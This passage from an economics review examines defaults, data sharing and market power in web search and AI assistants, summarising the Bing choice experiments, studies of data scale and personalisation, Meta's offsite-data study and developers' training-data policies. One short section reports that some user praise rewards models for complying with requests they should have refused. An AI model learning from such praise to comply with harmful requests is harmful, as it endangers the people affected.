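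Langus and Lipatov, who also work for an economic consultancy, object that the result depends on special assumptions. The challenger must need exclusive control of the data to enter the primary market and must not already have a useful stock of it. The dominant company must be able to move first and win the users before the challenger can react. The model assumes that only one company can get the data, but two companies can both collect it from people who use both services. Google's purchase of the tracker maker Fitbit is a standard illustration of the theory, but Langus and Lipatov doubt that Fitbit was ever likely to enter search advertising. They consider Microsoft, Amazon or Apple much more credible challengers.

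The theory fits assistants better than fitness trackers in that an assistant company is a realistic challenger to a search engine, because it already answers many of the same questions. Google therefore has reason to spend more on Gemini than Gemini could earn by itself. But the part of the theory about keeping a challenger out is much weaker for assistants, because OpenAI has its own large store of conversations, which Google can't take away by winning users now. The funding part still applies, since a company that can make money from assistant data in search advertising can afford to give the assistant away.

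Google's Personal Intelligence is also a milder case than the one in the model because it is optional. The condition closest to privacy-policy tying was the March 2026 requirement to leave the Keep Activity setting on.

Condorelli and Padilla consider several remedies, including a ban on combining the data and a duty to share it with rivals if the user agrees. Padilla prefers the ban because it is less likely to discourage companies from investing. If both companies had to share, the challenger would expect to hand its data to the monopolist on entry and might therefore stay out. Their proposed remedies therefore apply only to the dominant company. Hagiu and Wright describe a separate danger, that sharing weakens the competition for users. Langus and Lipatov reply that a ban could deprive users of a better service, and that the monopolist might still enter the secondary market just to keep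 the data away from a rival.

### Telling efficiency from exclusion

A company may also have good reasons to integrate its products other than excluding rivals. If building the assistant into the base product cuts the assistant's cost from 2 to 1, the company in the first example earns 13 from the package instead of 12. Customers save time with one sign-in, one bill and one set of permissions. An assistant that can read a customer's calendar can answer questions that a separate one can't. Langus and Lipatov think these benefits are more common in practice than the harms, though they describe this as an intuition and say that comprehensive evidence is lacking.

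Combining data also has drawbacks for people who care about privacy. *The Regulatory Trade-Off* (Sellitto 2026) models two competing platforms that combine data across their services. Combining more data improves the service for everyone and makes advertising more personal, which some users like and others dislike. For example, if combining data improves the service by 2 but personalised advertising harms a privacy-minded user by 3, that user loses 1 overall. If opting out of the advertising takes time and effort worth 0.5, the user could opt out and gain 1.5 instead. Making it easier to opt out therefore helps these users without harming the rest. Keeping each service's data separate raises welfare only if the harm to privacy exceeds the gains in quality and advertising.

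This works because users who opt out in Sellitto's model still get the better service. An assistant that uses personal context needs to read the data to provide the service, so a user who stops it from reading their email loses the benefit. The choice is easier when the company wants the data for a second purpose, such as training, because it can ask for that permission separately.

The clearest evidence would come from cases where a company could have had the benefit of integration without restricting rivals. A platform owner can build in its own assistant and still give rivals the same access to a user's email, with the user's permission. If rivals' assistants then worked just as well, refusing them access would serve mainly to exclude them. Gilbert and Riordan (2007) use "technological tie" to mean a product design that favours a company's own system, whether through physical integration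 or by withholding technical information that rivals need. Testing assistants before and after such a tie could show whether the owner's got better or the rivals' got worse.

Prices are a less reliable sign that a company is using a tie to exclude rivals. In Whinston's model, the tie loses money unless the rival leaves the market, so accepting that loss would reveal the company's intent. In Choi and Jeon's model, the tie is profitable from the start, so the company's accounts would not distinguish it from any successful product.

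To test the effect of privacy-policy tying, a company or regulator could offer some users the same service with a free choice about combining their data. If most agreed and their service improved, combining the data would have some value to them. If most refused, much of the earlier consent would have been given only because the service required it. The wording of the question and the default option would affect users' choices, so the experiment would have to vary both.

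## Randomised experiments on search engines

Researchers can test how many people would leave a default if they thought about it, and they have done so most thoroughly in web search. Google handles about 90% of searches worldwide, pays about $26 billion a year for default positions, and collects far more search data than any rival. In a randomised experiment, people are assigned to treatments by chance, so if the groups are large enough, a later difference between them comes from the treatment rather than from who is in each group.

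### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited American adults from an online survey panel in spring 2024. All of them searched with Google or Microsoft's Bing on a computer, using the Chrome or Edge browser. A browser extension recorded their searches for two months, and also retrieved those from the weeks before. Of the 2,354 people who installed it, 1,461 met the conditions for the analysis and kept it to the end. About 96% of them were Google users, whom the researchers divided at random into four groups:

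- The control group learned how to change their browser's bookmarks, which has nothing to do with search engines.
- The active-choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and got step-by-step help in setting it.
- The bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for at least 90% of their searches over two weeks. They then made an active choice without payment.
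- The default-change group could earn $10 by switching to Bing for two days. Nobody reminded them to switch back.

Almost nobody left Google when asked to choose a search engine. Bing's share of searches in the active-choice group rose from 0.7% to 1.9%, so most people stayed with Google because they preferred it, or thought they did, and not because the right settings menu was hard to find.

Payment led many more people to switch to Bing. During the two weeks, Bing's share was 31% among people offered $1, 64% at $10 and 74% at $25. Many people therefore had only a weak preference for Google, while others would not give it up even for $25. Of those who switched for $10, 33% stayed with Bing once the money stopped. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of searches in the bonus group, including people who had refused the offer, compared with 2.5% in the active-choice group. Both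 groups had made an active choice, but only the bonus group had first been paid to use Bing.

Before the trial, Google users rated the two search engines on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better), and their average was −1.43. Using Bing for two weeks raised the average by 0.53. Of those who stayed with Bing, 66% said that it was better than they had expected and 57% said that they had got used to it. Participants could give both reasons, so the experiment cannot fully separate correcting a mistaken belief from forming a habit. Allcott and colleagues also ran their model assuming that people had formed a habit, and its predictions for market shares hardly changed.

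In the default-change group, 81% accepted the $10 two-day offer. Among those who switched, Bing's share was 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Of those who stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. The second group shows inattention, in which people stay with an option because they never get round to reconsidering it. Bing's share settled at 40% in the default-change group as a whole, compared with 22% in the bonus group. Part of that gap arose because more people accepted the two-day offer. Among people who switched, Bing's final share was 46% in the default-change group and 35% in the bonus group.

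The 65 Bing users in the analysis behaved differently. In their active-choice group, Google's share rose from 3.8% to 18%, and paying people to use Google for two weeks produced no further gain, apparently because they already knew what Google was like. The result is tentative because the sample is small, but it fits the idea that mistaken beliefs mainly protect the market leader, whose product most people have tried.

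The researchers also deliberately made Bing worse for half the people in the $10 group, using the extension to reverse the order of the ordinary results on each page without telling them. The share of searches that led to a click on the top result fell by 15 percentage points, and users gave Bing lower ratings. Yet Bing's later market share was only 3.4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance, although the true loss could be as large as 9 points. Before trying Bing, Google users had expected its results to be almost as poor as the reversed ones.

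The experimental figures have barely changed since the 2025 version of *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. The increase in Bing's share from active choice is now 1.2 percentage points, up from 1.1, and the proportion who stayed with Bing after the paid trial is still 33%. The proportion of Bing users who chose Google has fallen from 16% to 14%.

### How inattention and mistaken beliefs combine

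Allcott and colleagues used the results to estimate a model of how people choose a search engine, so that they could predict the effects of policies they had not tried. Each person starts with the default in their browser. A fraction φ never reconsider it. The rest sooner or later pick the search engine they believe is better, after allowing for the cost of switching. The share of the search engine that is not the default is therefore

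(1 − φ) × S

where S is the fraction of people who would choose it if they were paying attention. The estimate of φ is 34%. The cost of switching came to less than one cent per two-week period, so it hardly matters.

People's beliefs about a search engine affect how many would choose it. In the model, 2.7% of Chrome users would choose Bing now, and 18% would choose it once they had used it. If everyone had used Bing but Google remained the default, Bing would get 18% of the 66% of users who reconsider their search engine, or about 12% of Chrome users. If Bing were the default, it would also keep the 34% who never reconsider, for a total of 46%. Being the default is therefore worth 34 percentage points, even though switching takes almost no effort.

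The learning effect is small in dollar terms. Before trying Bing, the median Chrome user would want $3.20 to use it for two weeks, and afterwards $2.99. The 21-cent difference changes many people's choices because so many are nearly indifferent between the search engines.

The table gives the model's predictions for the US desktop market. Consumer benefit is the dollar value to users of having the search engine they prefer.

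| Scenario | Google's share | Change in consumer benefit per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Current situation | 88.9% | – |
| All users attentive and informed, with no switching cost | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| All users attentive, with no switching cost, but beliefs unchanged | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| All users informed, but as inattentive as now | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
| Choice screen in Chrome only | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
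| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen in Chrome | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

Google keeps about three-quarters of the market even when every user is attentive and informed. Most of its lead therefore comes from people who prefer it, and about 13 percentage points come from inattention, mistaken beliefs and switching costs. Only those 13 points are entrenchment, although past advantages may also have helped Google become the product people prefer.

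Poor information and inattention together protect Google more than their separate effects suggest. Better information alone would reduce Google's share by 9 points, and attention alone would slightly increase it. An informed user who never reconsiders the default stays with Google, and an attentive user with a low opinion of Bing chooses Google anyway. A policy that addresses only one of these problems would therefore leave many users with Google.

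Defaults also protect Bing. Edge uses Bing by default, and some Edge users would prefer Google but have never changed the setting. Their gains from being made to choose account for nearly all of the $5.92 average, and equal about $42 a year per Edge user. Making everyone choose would raise Google's share slightly. This is one reason choice screens, which regulators have imposed in Europe, may do little to reduce concentration.

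Making Bing the default everywhere would move the most users to Bing, but many of them would strongly prefer Google and never switch back. A two-week Bing default followed by a choice would lower Google's share by 15 percentage points with almost no harm to users. The 2025 version estimated this effect at 16.7 points, and Bing's share with attentive and informed users at 26% instead of the current 24%. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy would be hard to carry out. They wrote in ProMarket that competition policy should help users make informed choices without forcing them to move to Bing.

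The experiment covered only computers, and switching may be harder on phones. The participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall, and people who take surveys for money may respond unusually strongly to a $10 offer. Reweighting the sample by age, income and education gave similar results, but reweighting cannot correct for unusual sensitivity to payment. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had done litigation consulting for Google. The ruling in the US search case cites the study, which Allcott's *Research* page lists as conditionally accepted by the *American Economic Review*.

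### Would Google's data help Bing?

Allcott and colleagues also estimated what Bing would gain from Google's query and click records, which is of practical interest now that the EU has ordered Google to share search data with rivals. They modelled this from Microsoft's search logs rather than by randomly varying how much data Bing had, and they call the analysis more speculative than the rest of their study.

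The researchers took 43,991 search terms that Bing had no record of from the previous year, and followed them for a year as searches accumulated. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the proportion of searches in which the user clicks the top result. Comparing popular terms with rare ones would be misleading, because "facebook.com" is both common and easy to answer. Following the same term over time can also mislead, because people who search for a news event on the first day may click more than those who only want to check a date a month later. So the researchers counted only the changes in clicks that they could predict from the result Bing put at the top. This assumes that more data affects clicks only by changing which results Bing shows and in what order.

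They estimate that going from one earlier search to 5,000 raises the click-through rate by 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point for every doubling. Unlike the worked curve for AI assistants, this curve has no maximum. A search engine with nine times as much data on every term would always be about 1.6 points ahead, however many users the two engines had in total. Access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

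The model then combines this gain with the weak response to quality that users showed in the experiment. Sharing the data leaves Google's market share at 88.9%, because the improvement is small and most Google users would never see it. Even if users were attentive and informed, sharing would reduce Google's share by less than half a percentage point. The weakest part of the calculation is users' response to quality, which the experiment measured imprecisely. When Allcott and colleagues used the strongest response consistent with their results, data sharing still mattered much less than inattention and mistaken beliefs.

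Bing is already a large search engine, however. Its logs reveal little about how much a much smaller rival would gain.

### Experiments that changed the data

Lei, Chen and Sen (2024), in *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, worked with a Chinese technology company whose app included a search product. When a user began typing, the app suggested ways to complete the query. Some suggestions came from the company's own data and others from the country's leading search engine, which charged per request. For 108 days in 2021, the company withheld the search engine's suggestions from a random half of 2.3 million users. The app's ranking software and appearance stayed the same.

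Without the leader's suggestions, users were 4.6% less likely to click on a suggestion and used the search button 5.7% more, but they did not search less often. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions reduces clicks on the top search result by 1.85%, which implies that clicks on the top result fell by a little under 1%. The effect was larger for heavy users than for light users.

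The loss shrank from 8% to 9% in the first three weeks to about 4% in the last few, so a short experiment would have roughly doubled the estimated value of the leader's help. Lei and colleagues attribute the recovery to the company's own data. Users who saw only its suggestions gave it more clicks to learn from, and the company kept the two groups' data separate. The loss was about 85% smaller for queries that the same user had entered before. It was also smaller for queries that many other users had entered, which suggests both within-user and across-user learning. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the experiment did not randomise which queries people repeated.

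A follower can therefore make up part of its data disadvantage fairly quickly, although the one in this experiment had not closed the gap after 16 weeks. The experiment also suggests that a company that relies on the leader's suggestions may collect less useful data of its own. This drawback of compulsory sharing differs from the weaker competition for users in Hagiu and Wright's model. Lei and colleagues propose a compromise in which the smaller company keeps the leader's suggestions but ranks them lower.

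Their experiment cannot separate the effect of the leader's data from that of its software, since the company received finished suggestions. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of data, using an experiment run with Cliqz, a small German search engine, in April 2020. Cliqz kept its software and its index of web pages fixed and produced results for the same 5,000 queries with 12 different amounts of user data, from 0.1% to 100% of what it had. At 10%, a link that users had clicked ten times counted as clicked once. The experiment varied the data behind each query and did not assign users to different versions.

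Hundreds of people then rated results from Cliqz, Google and Bing for 493 of these queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them. For popular queries, Cliqz did about as well with 20% of its data as with all of it, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, Cliqz's results were worse, and they kept improving with more data up to the full amount. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones.

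Each of the rare queries appeared about once a week in Cliqz's data, but together they made up 74% of searches. Whether a query is rare depends on the size of the search engine. A query that Cliqz's users entered once a week could reach Google many times a day, so Google may have plenty of data on it.

This can be reconciled with the Bing estimates. If each doubling of data improves results by a similar amount, a search engine that has seen a query once gains far more from the leader's records than one that has seen it a thousand times, so data sharing should help a newcomer like Cliqz more than it helps Bing. Klein and colleagues could not tell whether Cliqz would have matched Google with enough data, and they call sharing necessary but probably insufficient for competition. A newcomer with better results would still have to persuade people to try it. Cliqz announced its closure shortly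 after the experiment.

### What should carry over to AI assistants

The finding on inattention is the most likely to carry over, because inattention has little to do with how a search engine works. But the 34% estimate may not hold, since it comes from people using search engines on computers.

Mistaken beliefs about rivals' quality should affect the choice of AI assistant too. People can judge an assistant properly only by using it, and few will spend two weeks with one they expect to be worse. But in search, Google had both the default and the reputation, whereas among assistants ChatGPT had the early lead and Google, Apple and Microsoft own the devices and programs. Putting Gemini in front of ChatGPT users may work like the paid trial of Bing and teach some of them that a rival is better than they thought. The default would then help a challenger, at least until it became the leader.

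The near-zero switching cost for search engines probably won't carry over to AI assistants. A search engine needs to know little about its user, while someone who changes assistants may lose months of saved preferences. A two-week trial would also understate the quality of an assistant that improves as it learns about its user, unless it belongs to a platform owner and can already read the user's email. To measure the effect of losing saved data, researchers could pay people to change assistants and let a random half take their chat history with them.

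Users' weak response to worse search results is a less certain guide to how they would respond to a worse AI assistant. Someone looking for a familiar website can find it even when the results are in the wrong order, but it is hard to overlook the damage when an assistant books the wrong flight. People may therefore leave a poor assistant sooner than a poor search engine, which would make being the default less valuable.

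The estimates of the value of data are the findings least likely to apply to AI assistants. Click records help a search engine because many people enter the same query and choose among the same links. Requests to an assistant are often longer and more specific, and a language model can answer new ones using what it learned from other text. Rare queries may therefore be a smaller obstacle for a new assistant than they were for Cliqz.

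There is also evidence that people will leave a default for a different kind of product. Shi, Zhu and Gu of Bocconi University studied the staged release of ChatGPT's search feature, using records from more than 45,000 American households. According to PPC Land's *Wider ChatGPT Search access cuts traditional search 9.4%, study finds* (2026), wider access reduced queries on traditional search engines by 9.4% on average, and by 17% after twenty weeks. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because OpenAI decided who got access and when. It also concerns a move from search engines to an assistant, which may be easier to prompt than a move between two similar assistants.

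## Statistical studies of how much extra user data helps

Few companies let researchers change a product's data on purpose, so most estimates of what user data is worth come from company logs or from moments when a company changed how much data it kept. A company can gain data by attracting more users, learning more about each one, or collecting a new kind of information. Connecting Gmail to Gemini gives Google a longer record of each user and different information about them, without adding users.

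### More users

The simplest way to estimate the value of more users is to compare common search terms with rare ones. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) does this using a web browser's logs of hundreds of billions of searches on two large, unnamed search engines. The click-through rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the most common terms than for the rarest. As with Bing's logs, part of that gap exists only because common terms are easier to answer.

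He and colleagues therefore followed about 8,000 nearly new terms on one search engine and 10,000 on the other. Each had fewer than 200 clicks in the first three months of the logs and between 1,000 and 2,000 over the year. As these terms went from 100 clicks to 1,000, their click-through rate rose by about 2 points, from around 70%. Learning seemed to slow after that, so He and colleagues think most of the 20-point difference arises because some terms are easier than others. Their 2-point estimate is close to the one from Bing's logs, where a gain of half a point per doubling of data implies 1.7 points over the same range.

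The improvement came from better ranking rather than new web pages, since about 98% of clicks went to pages already known to the search engine. Searches for one term also improved results for others. Few people may ever have searched for "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant", but a search engine can answer it using data from searches for restaurants in Pasadena and for Ethiopian restaurants elsewhere. He and colleagues grouped terms that led users to similar pages, and found that 1.1 billion terms expressed only about 120 million different intentions. They estimate that 1,000 extra searches for related terms raise the click-through rate by about 2 percentage points, although the true figure could be between almost zero and 4.5.

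Whether 2 points is a lot depends on how well a newcomer could do without user data. If it could start at 60% and established search engines are at 70%, then 2 or 3 points would be 20% to 30% of the gap. He and colleagues also note that a major improvement in software could outweigh the larger company's data advantage. Five of the six authors worked at Microsoft, which would benefit if regulators saw Google's search data as a source of market power.

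### A longer history of each user

Data from more users can show what people who search for "java" most often want, but not whether a particular person wants coffee, the programming language or a holiday in Indonesia. *Search Personalization Using Machine Learning* (Yoganarasimhan, 2020) measured how much a person's own history helps, using a month of logs from Yandex, the leading Russian search engine, that covered 5.7 million users and 64 million clicks. Yoganarasimhan trained a model to reorder the first page of results for each user, then checked whether it would have put the results that people clicked nearer the top than Yandex had.

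Personalisation reduced the average error in the position of clicked results by 9.4% and raised clicks on the top result by 3.5%. The error fell by 6.7% for users with no more than 10 earlier searches, nearly 8% for those with up to 50, and almost 12.5% for those with at least 100. People with very short histories got more than half the benefit that heavy users did. However, these groups contain different people, and heavy users may be more predictable for other reasons.

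The gain was largest for search terms that people used to look for different things, and was over 18% for terms that had led users to ten or more different pages. It was smallest when people were using the search engine to reach a particular website. Many requests to an AI assistant are open-ended, which suggests that personal history could matter more there than in ordinary search. Yoganarasimhan did not test the new rankings on live users, who might dislike personalised results or click differently when they see them.

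Old search history seems to be much less useful than recent history. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied what happened when search engines, under pressure from European data protection authorities, shortened how long they kept identifiable search records. Yahoo cut its retention period from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing cut its from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Chiou and Tucker checked in British web traffic whether more people then left these search engines for another search site, which would suggest that the results had got worse. They compared the change with traffic from the other large search engines over the same weeks.

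They found no significant change in either case, and none when Yahoo went back to 18 months in 2011. But their estimates are less precise over longer periods. On average, each search site in the data received 0.85% of the clicks leaving a search engine. With two months of data, the results rule out an increase of more than about 0.03 percentage points after Bing's change. With six months, they are compatible with an increase of 0.23 points for Bing and 0.28 for Yahoo, more than a quarter of the average. Repeat searches are also a crude measure of quality, and neither company was the market leader. Yahoo said it needed the longer records to personalise its services and keep up with competitors. Tucker had received funding from Google for other research.

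The policies mainly removed details that could identify people, such as internet addresses, so Yahoo and Bing may have kept the pooled record of which results people clicked. If so, the study tested the value of each person's search history and provides little evidence about the value of having more users. Its findings are also consistent with the Yandex results, in which less than a month of history produced clear gains. Once a company knows someone's recent searches, searches from a year earlier may reveal little more about their tastes.

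This would make it easier to change AI assistants, because a new assistant could learn a user's preferences fairly quickly. It would not help the new assistant learn facts about the user's past. An assistant with ten years of someone's email can find out when they last renewed their passport, but recent conversations cannot replace the message that contains the date.

### When users and histories reinforce each other

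A search engine can also use what it knows about individuals to learn more from everyone's clicks. Suppose programmers who search for "java" usually click on the same page. The search engine can show that page first to the next programmer, but only if it can tell which users are programmers. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found in Yahoo's logs that more data on each user made learning across users more efficient.

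A 2019 draft of the study, *Data Network Effects*, describes logs of about 80 million searches by 29 million users for 67,000 terms in July 2010. Schäfer and Sapi counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result, and compared the first 100 searches for each term with the last 100. They then grouped the terms by how many searches the logs contained, on average, for each person who had searched for them.

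Among search terms that began with a 25% success rate and had 10,000 searches in the month, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points where users had long histories and by about 4.8 points where they had short ones. Both groups showed diminishing returns to additional searches. The logs date from when Yahoo kept identifiable records for only three months, so even the long histories were probably not very long.

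Schäfer and Sapi describe the process with a learning curve on which quality, between 0 and 1, is

1 − (1 − μ)/S^δ

where S is the number of searches for a term, μ is the quality of the results at the first search, and δ is the speed of learning. Longer histories raise δ. Suppose that μ is 0.25, and that δ is 0.1 for a search engine with short histories and 0.2 for one with long histories. After 1,000 searches, their quality is 62% and 81%. The search engine with short histories needs a million searches to reach 81%, so it would need a thousand times as many users to learn as much in the same time. By then the other search engine, if it has also had a million searches, is at 95%. The gap has narrowed from 19 points to 14 and will eventually close, because neither can exceed 100%.

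The numbers in this example are illustrative, and the evidence for the effect is correlational. People who search a lot may use terms that are easier to answer, which would produce better results without extra learning. Schäfer and Sapi show that, on their curve, this could explain the pattern only if the difference in difficulty were larger for more popular terms. They consider that unlikely, but they can't rule it out with a month of logs.

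If Schäfer and Sapi are right, two companies with the same number of users can learn at different speeds. An earlier published version of their paper, *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (2020), concludes that a search engine with longer user histories may improve faster than an equally efficient rival with as many users. The 2019 draft adds that merging databases across services with many of the same users could create an advantage that is hard to overcome, although they did not observe such a merger. Similarly, Google's knowledge of a Gemini user's emails and searches could help it interpret that person's feedback and so improve Gemini for other people.

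The same mechanism limits what data portability can achieve. Someone who moves their history to a new service improves that service for themselves, but the new provider learns faster only if many others do the same. Each person has little reason to consider that benefit to others, so too few may move their data.

### Data from other products and sites

Adding a new source of data does not always help. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) studied Amazon's sales forecasts in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*. Statistical theory suggests that part of the forecasting error should shrink with the square root of the time a product has been on sale, so that four times as much history halves it, and that another part should shrink with the square root of the number of products. The forecasts improved the longer a product had been on sale, but data on more products made essentially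 no difference.

This is evidence against the idea that any large collection of data improves any product. But the additional data concerned other items, such as what people paid for a different toaster, whereas a company that connects its email service to its assistant gets more information about the same people.

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024), a study of online advertising, is closer to that situation. Meta knows what people do on Facebook and Instagram, and it also receives "offsite" data from other companies, whose websites and apps can report what a visitor looked at or bought. Meta uses this data to choose who sees an advertisement. The study estimates how much worse the advertising would be if Meta had to rely only on data from its own services.

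The researchers took live advertising campaigns that used offsite data and kept a random group of people from seeing the ads. The difference in purchases between this group and everyone else shows how many customers the ads won. For a small share of each campaign's traffic, they then made Meta's system choose the audience using only Meta's own data, and again held back a random group. Individual campaigns give noisy results, so they used statistical methods to estimate the range of true effects across many advertisers.

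The median cost of winning a customer was $38.16 with offsite data and would rise 31%, to $49.93, without it. An advertiser spending $10,000 would win about 200 customers instead of 262. Small advertisers would lose the most. Advertisements that used offsite data won more long-term customers for each dollar. An earlier draft estimated a 37% increase in cost and found that about 90% of the effects were losses, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The journal *Marketing Science* published the study in 2025.

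Meta already had billions of users and long histories for many of them, so the result shows that a different kind of data can be valuable even to a company with plenty of its own. This is probably because offsite data records the outcome advertisers care about. A "like" on Facebook is a weak sign that someone will buy running shoes, but a shop's website can report that they bought some. Email has a similar advantage for an assistant, since it contains the actual flight booking, which the assistant would otherwise have to guess from earlier chats.

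The 31% increase is probably larger than a permanent loss of the data would cause. Meta would have time to find better ways of using its own data, as the Chinese search company did after it lost the market leader's suggestions. The test also affected too little traffic to change ad prices, which would probably fall if ads became less effective for everyone. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta during the study. Meta could check the paper for confidential information but could not block publication over the results.

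The data in this study was valuable but not exclusive to Meta. Many shops also send the same information to Google, TikTok and Snap, so offsite data protects Meta from rivals less than one might infer from the 31% figure. But rivals can get the data a company collects in its own products only if the company or its users share it.

### Where returns flatten

The table sorts the results by what grew. The percentages and points are not comparable between rows, because each study measures quality differently.

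| What grew | Study | Effect | Did returns flatten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the same search term | He and colleagues | About 2 points more clicks from 100 to 1,000 | Yes, but more data still helped |
| Searches for related terms | He and colleagues | About 2 points per 1,000, very uncertain | Not measured |
| Searches per user | Yoganarasimhan | Error down 6.7% with up to 10, 12.5% with 100 or more | Partly; still improving at 100 |
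| Months of identifiable records | Chiou and Tucker | No detectable change | Apparently, after a few months |
| Searches per term, with longer user histories | Schäfer and Sapi | Gain of 8 points instead of 4.8 (2019 draft) | Yes, but later than with short histories |
| Time a product has been on sale | Bajari and colleagues | Better forecasts | Yes, in theory |
| Number of products | Bajari and colleagues | Almost none | Flat throughout |
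| Data from other companies' sites | Wernerfelt and colleagues | Cost per customer 31% higher without it | Not measured |

Returns flatten most clearly when a company collects more of the same data for the same task. This favours smaller developers, who can get most of the benefit with far fewer users. There is stronger evidence of a lasting advantage when a company combines different types of data about the same people, though there is less of it. Wernerfelt and colleagues compared having the data with not having it, so they did not test whether a third or fourth source would add as much.

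### From better predictions to market power

Most of these studies measure the quality of predictions, and better predictions do not necessarily win customers. In the paid trial of Bing, even deliberately worse results had little effect on its market share. Schäfer and Sapi acknowledge that how users respond to quality is an open question, and it can't be answered from their results. The advertising study measures something more closely tied to customers' choices, because advertisers notice what they pay to acquire each customer and can move their budgets elsewhere.

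Researchers also depend on the companies for data and can study only the logs that a company releases, for the period it chooses. Several of those who have done this work were employees. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the companies have different interests. Microsoft benefits from evidence that scale matters in search, while Meta benefits from evidence that restrictions on tracking hurt small businesses. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on newer data. Yahoo's logs are from 2010, and search engines now use language models that can interpret an unfamiliar query without any record of earlier clicks on it. Extra click data may therefore help less now than it did then.

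Ranking is also a simpler problem than writing. A search engine can pool clicks on the same list of links, but an AI assistant writes a new answer each time, and a "thumbs down" doesn't show which sentence was wrong or what a good answer would have been. A thousand ratings may therefore not improve an assistant as much as a thousand clicks improve a search engine. The benefits of personal history should carry over better from search to assistants, because a useful response in either product depends on what a particular user means by "java".

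## What user data does for language models

A language model can answer most questions before it has any users, so user data gives its developer a lead only if it adds something the public training text lacks.

### What platform content adds to public text

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. According to *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry*, OpenAI trained GPT-3 and xAI trained Grok entirely on publicly available web data. Meta pre-trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens.

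Posts and comments could add informal, recent and local language to a model's training data. Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train its models on the public posts of adults in the EU and on people's conversations with its assistant, so that the models would better reflect European cultures, languages and history. The benefit is most plausible for dialects and languages with little text online, and less plausible for English, which already fills much of the web. Other developers can also copy public posts, although a platform can make this difficult.

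Private data is harder for rivals to get, so the rules on using it matter more. The table shows what four developers train on by default when the user is an individual rather than a business. OpenAI's policies come from its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and the others come from the privacy and transparency pages of Google, Anthropic and Meta.

| Developer | Trains on by default | Leaves out |
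|---|---|---|
| Google | Saved Gemini chats, including uploads and material from connected apps | Temporary chats; audio and video from live conversations |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations and tasks in Codex, its coding agent | Temporary chats |
| Anthropic | Claude chats and coding sessions, including data from its Chrome extension | Incognito chats; files that Claude reads through a connection such as Google Drive |
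| Meta | Public Facebook and Instagram posts; conversations with its AI | In the EU, public data of people who object |

Users of the first three can opt out, but each company keeps some exceptions. If someone who has opted out of training gives a ChatGPT answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic may still train the models that enforce its rules on chats that its systems flag for safety review. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they agree, so most of its feedback has to come from consumers.

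Anthropic used to train only on the chats of people who had opted in. In September 2025 it began training on chats unless people opted out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). It now keeps users' data for five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they don't. Anthropic has no older consumer products, and it evidently considers chats worth having.

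How developers treat data from connected apps could matter more for competition. Anthropic excludes the raw content of a user's connected files from training, unless the user copies it into the chat. Google can train on chats in which Gemini has used someone's emails, and in October 2026 users still had to leave Keep Activity on to connect Gmail. Google can therefore learn from more examples of an assistant using personal records, including cases where it used them badly.

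Data can also flow from the assistant to the older products. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) describes a December 2025 policy under which Facebook collects the prompts and feedback people give Meta's AI and shares them across Meta's products. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to choose advertisements.

### How a conversation becomes a training signal

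Ratings are the simplest form of feedback, but the user's next message often contains more information. Someone who writes "I asked for a table" identifies a fault and explains how to fix it.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025), a study from Meta, classified the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% were opening requests, 40% were new requests, 27% retried an earlier request with some feedback, 5% repeated a request without feedback, and 1% expressed satisfaction. Excluding opening requests, 36% of messages contained feedback on a failed attempt, and 83% did after the fifth turn of a conversation.

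*WildReward* (2026) applied a stricter definition to a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages and found explicit complaints in only 17%. Another 82% contained no explicit feedback, and most of those were unrelated new requests. The two estimates differ partly because a message such as "could you add some statistics?" refines a request but is not an explicit complaint about the answer.

Some of this feedback would teach a model the wrong thing. *WildReward* notes that users complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some people praise a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

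Other feedback is sincere but applies to one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a model that learned from this to make all pasta vegan would be worse for most people. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, removed such cases using a language model, which classified only 48% of the feedback as applicable to everyone who asked the same question.

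### Experiments with real conversations

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on WildChat requests. When a user had given feedback, they had the model revise its answer accordingly, then trained it to prefer the revision to the original. In a second method, the model wrote 64 answers to each request, and a separate scoring model picked the best and worst using a summary of the user's tastes from earlier conversations.

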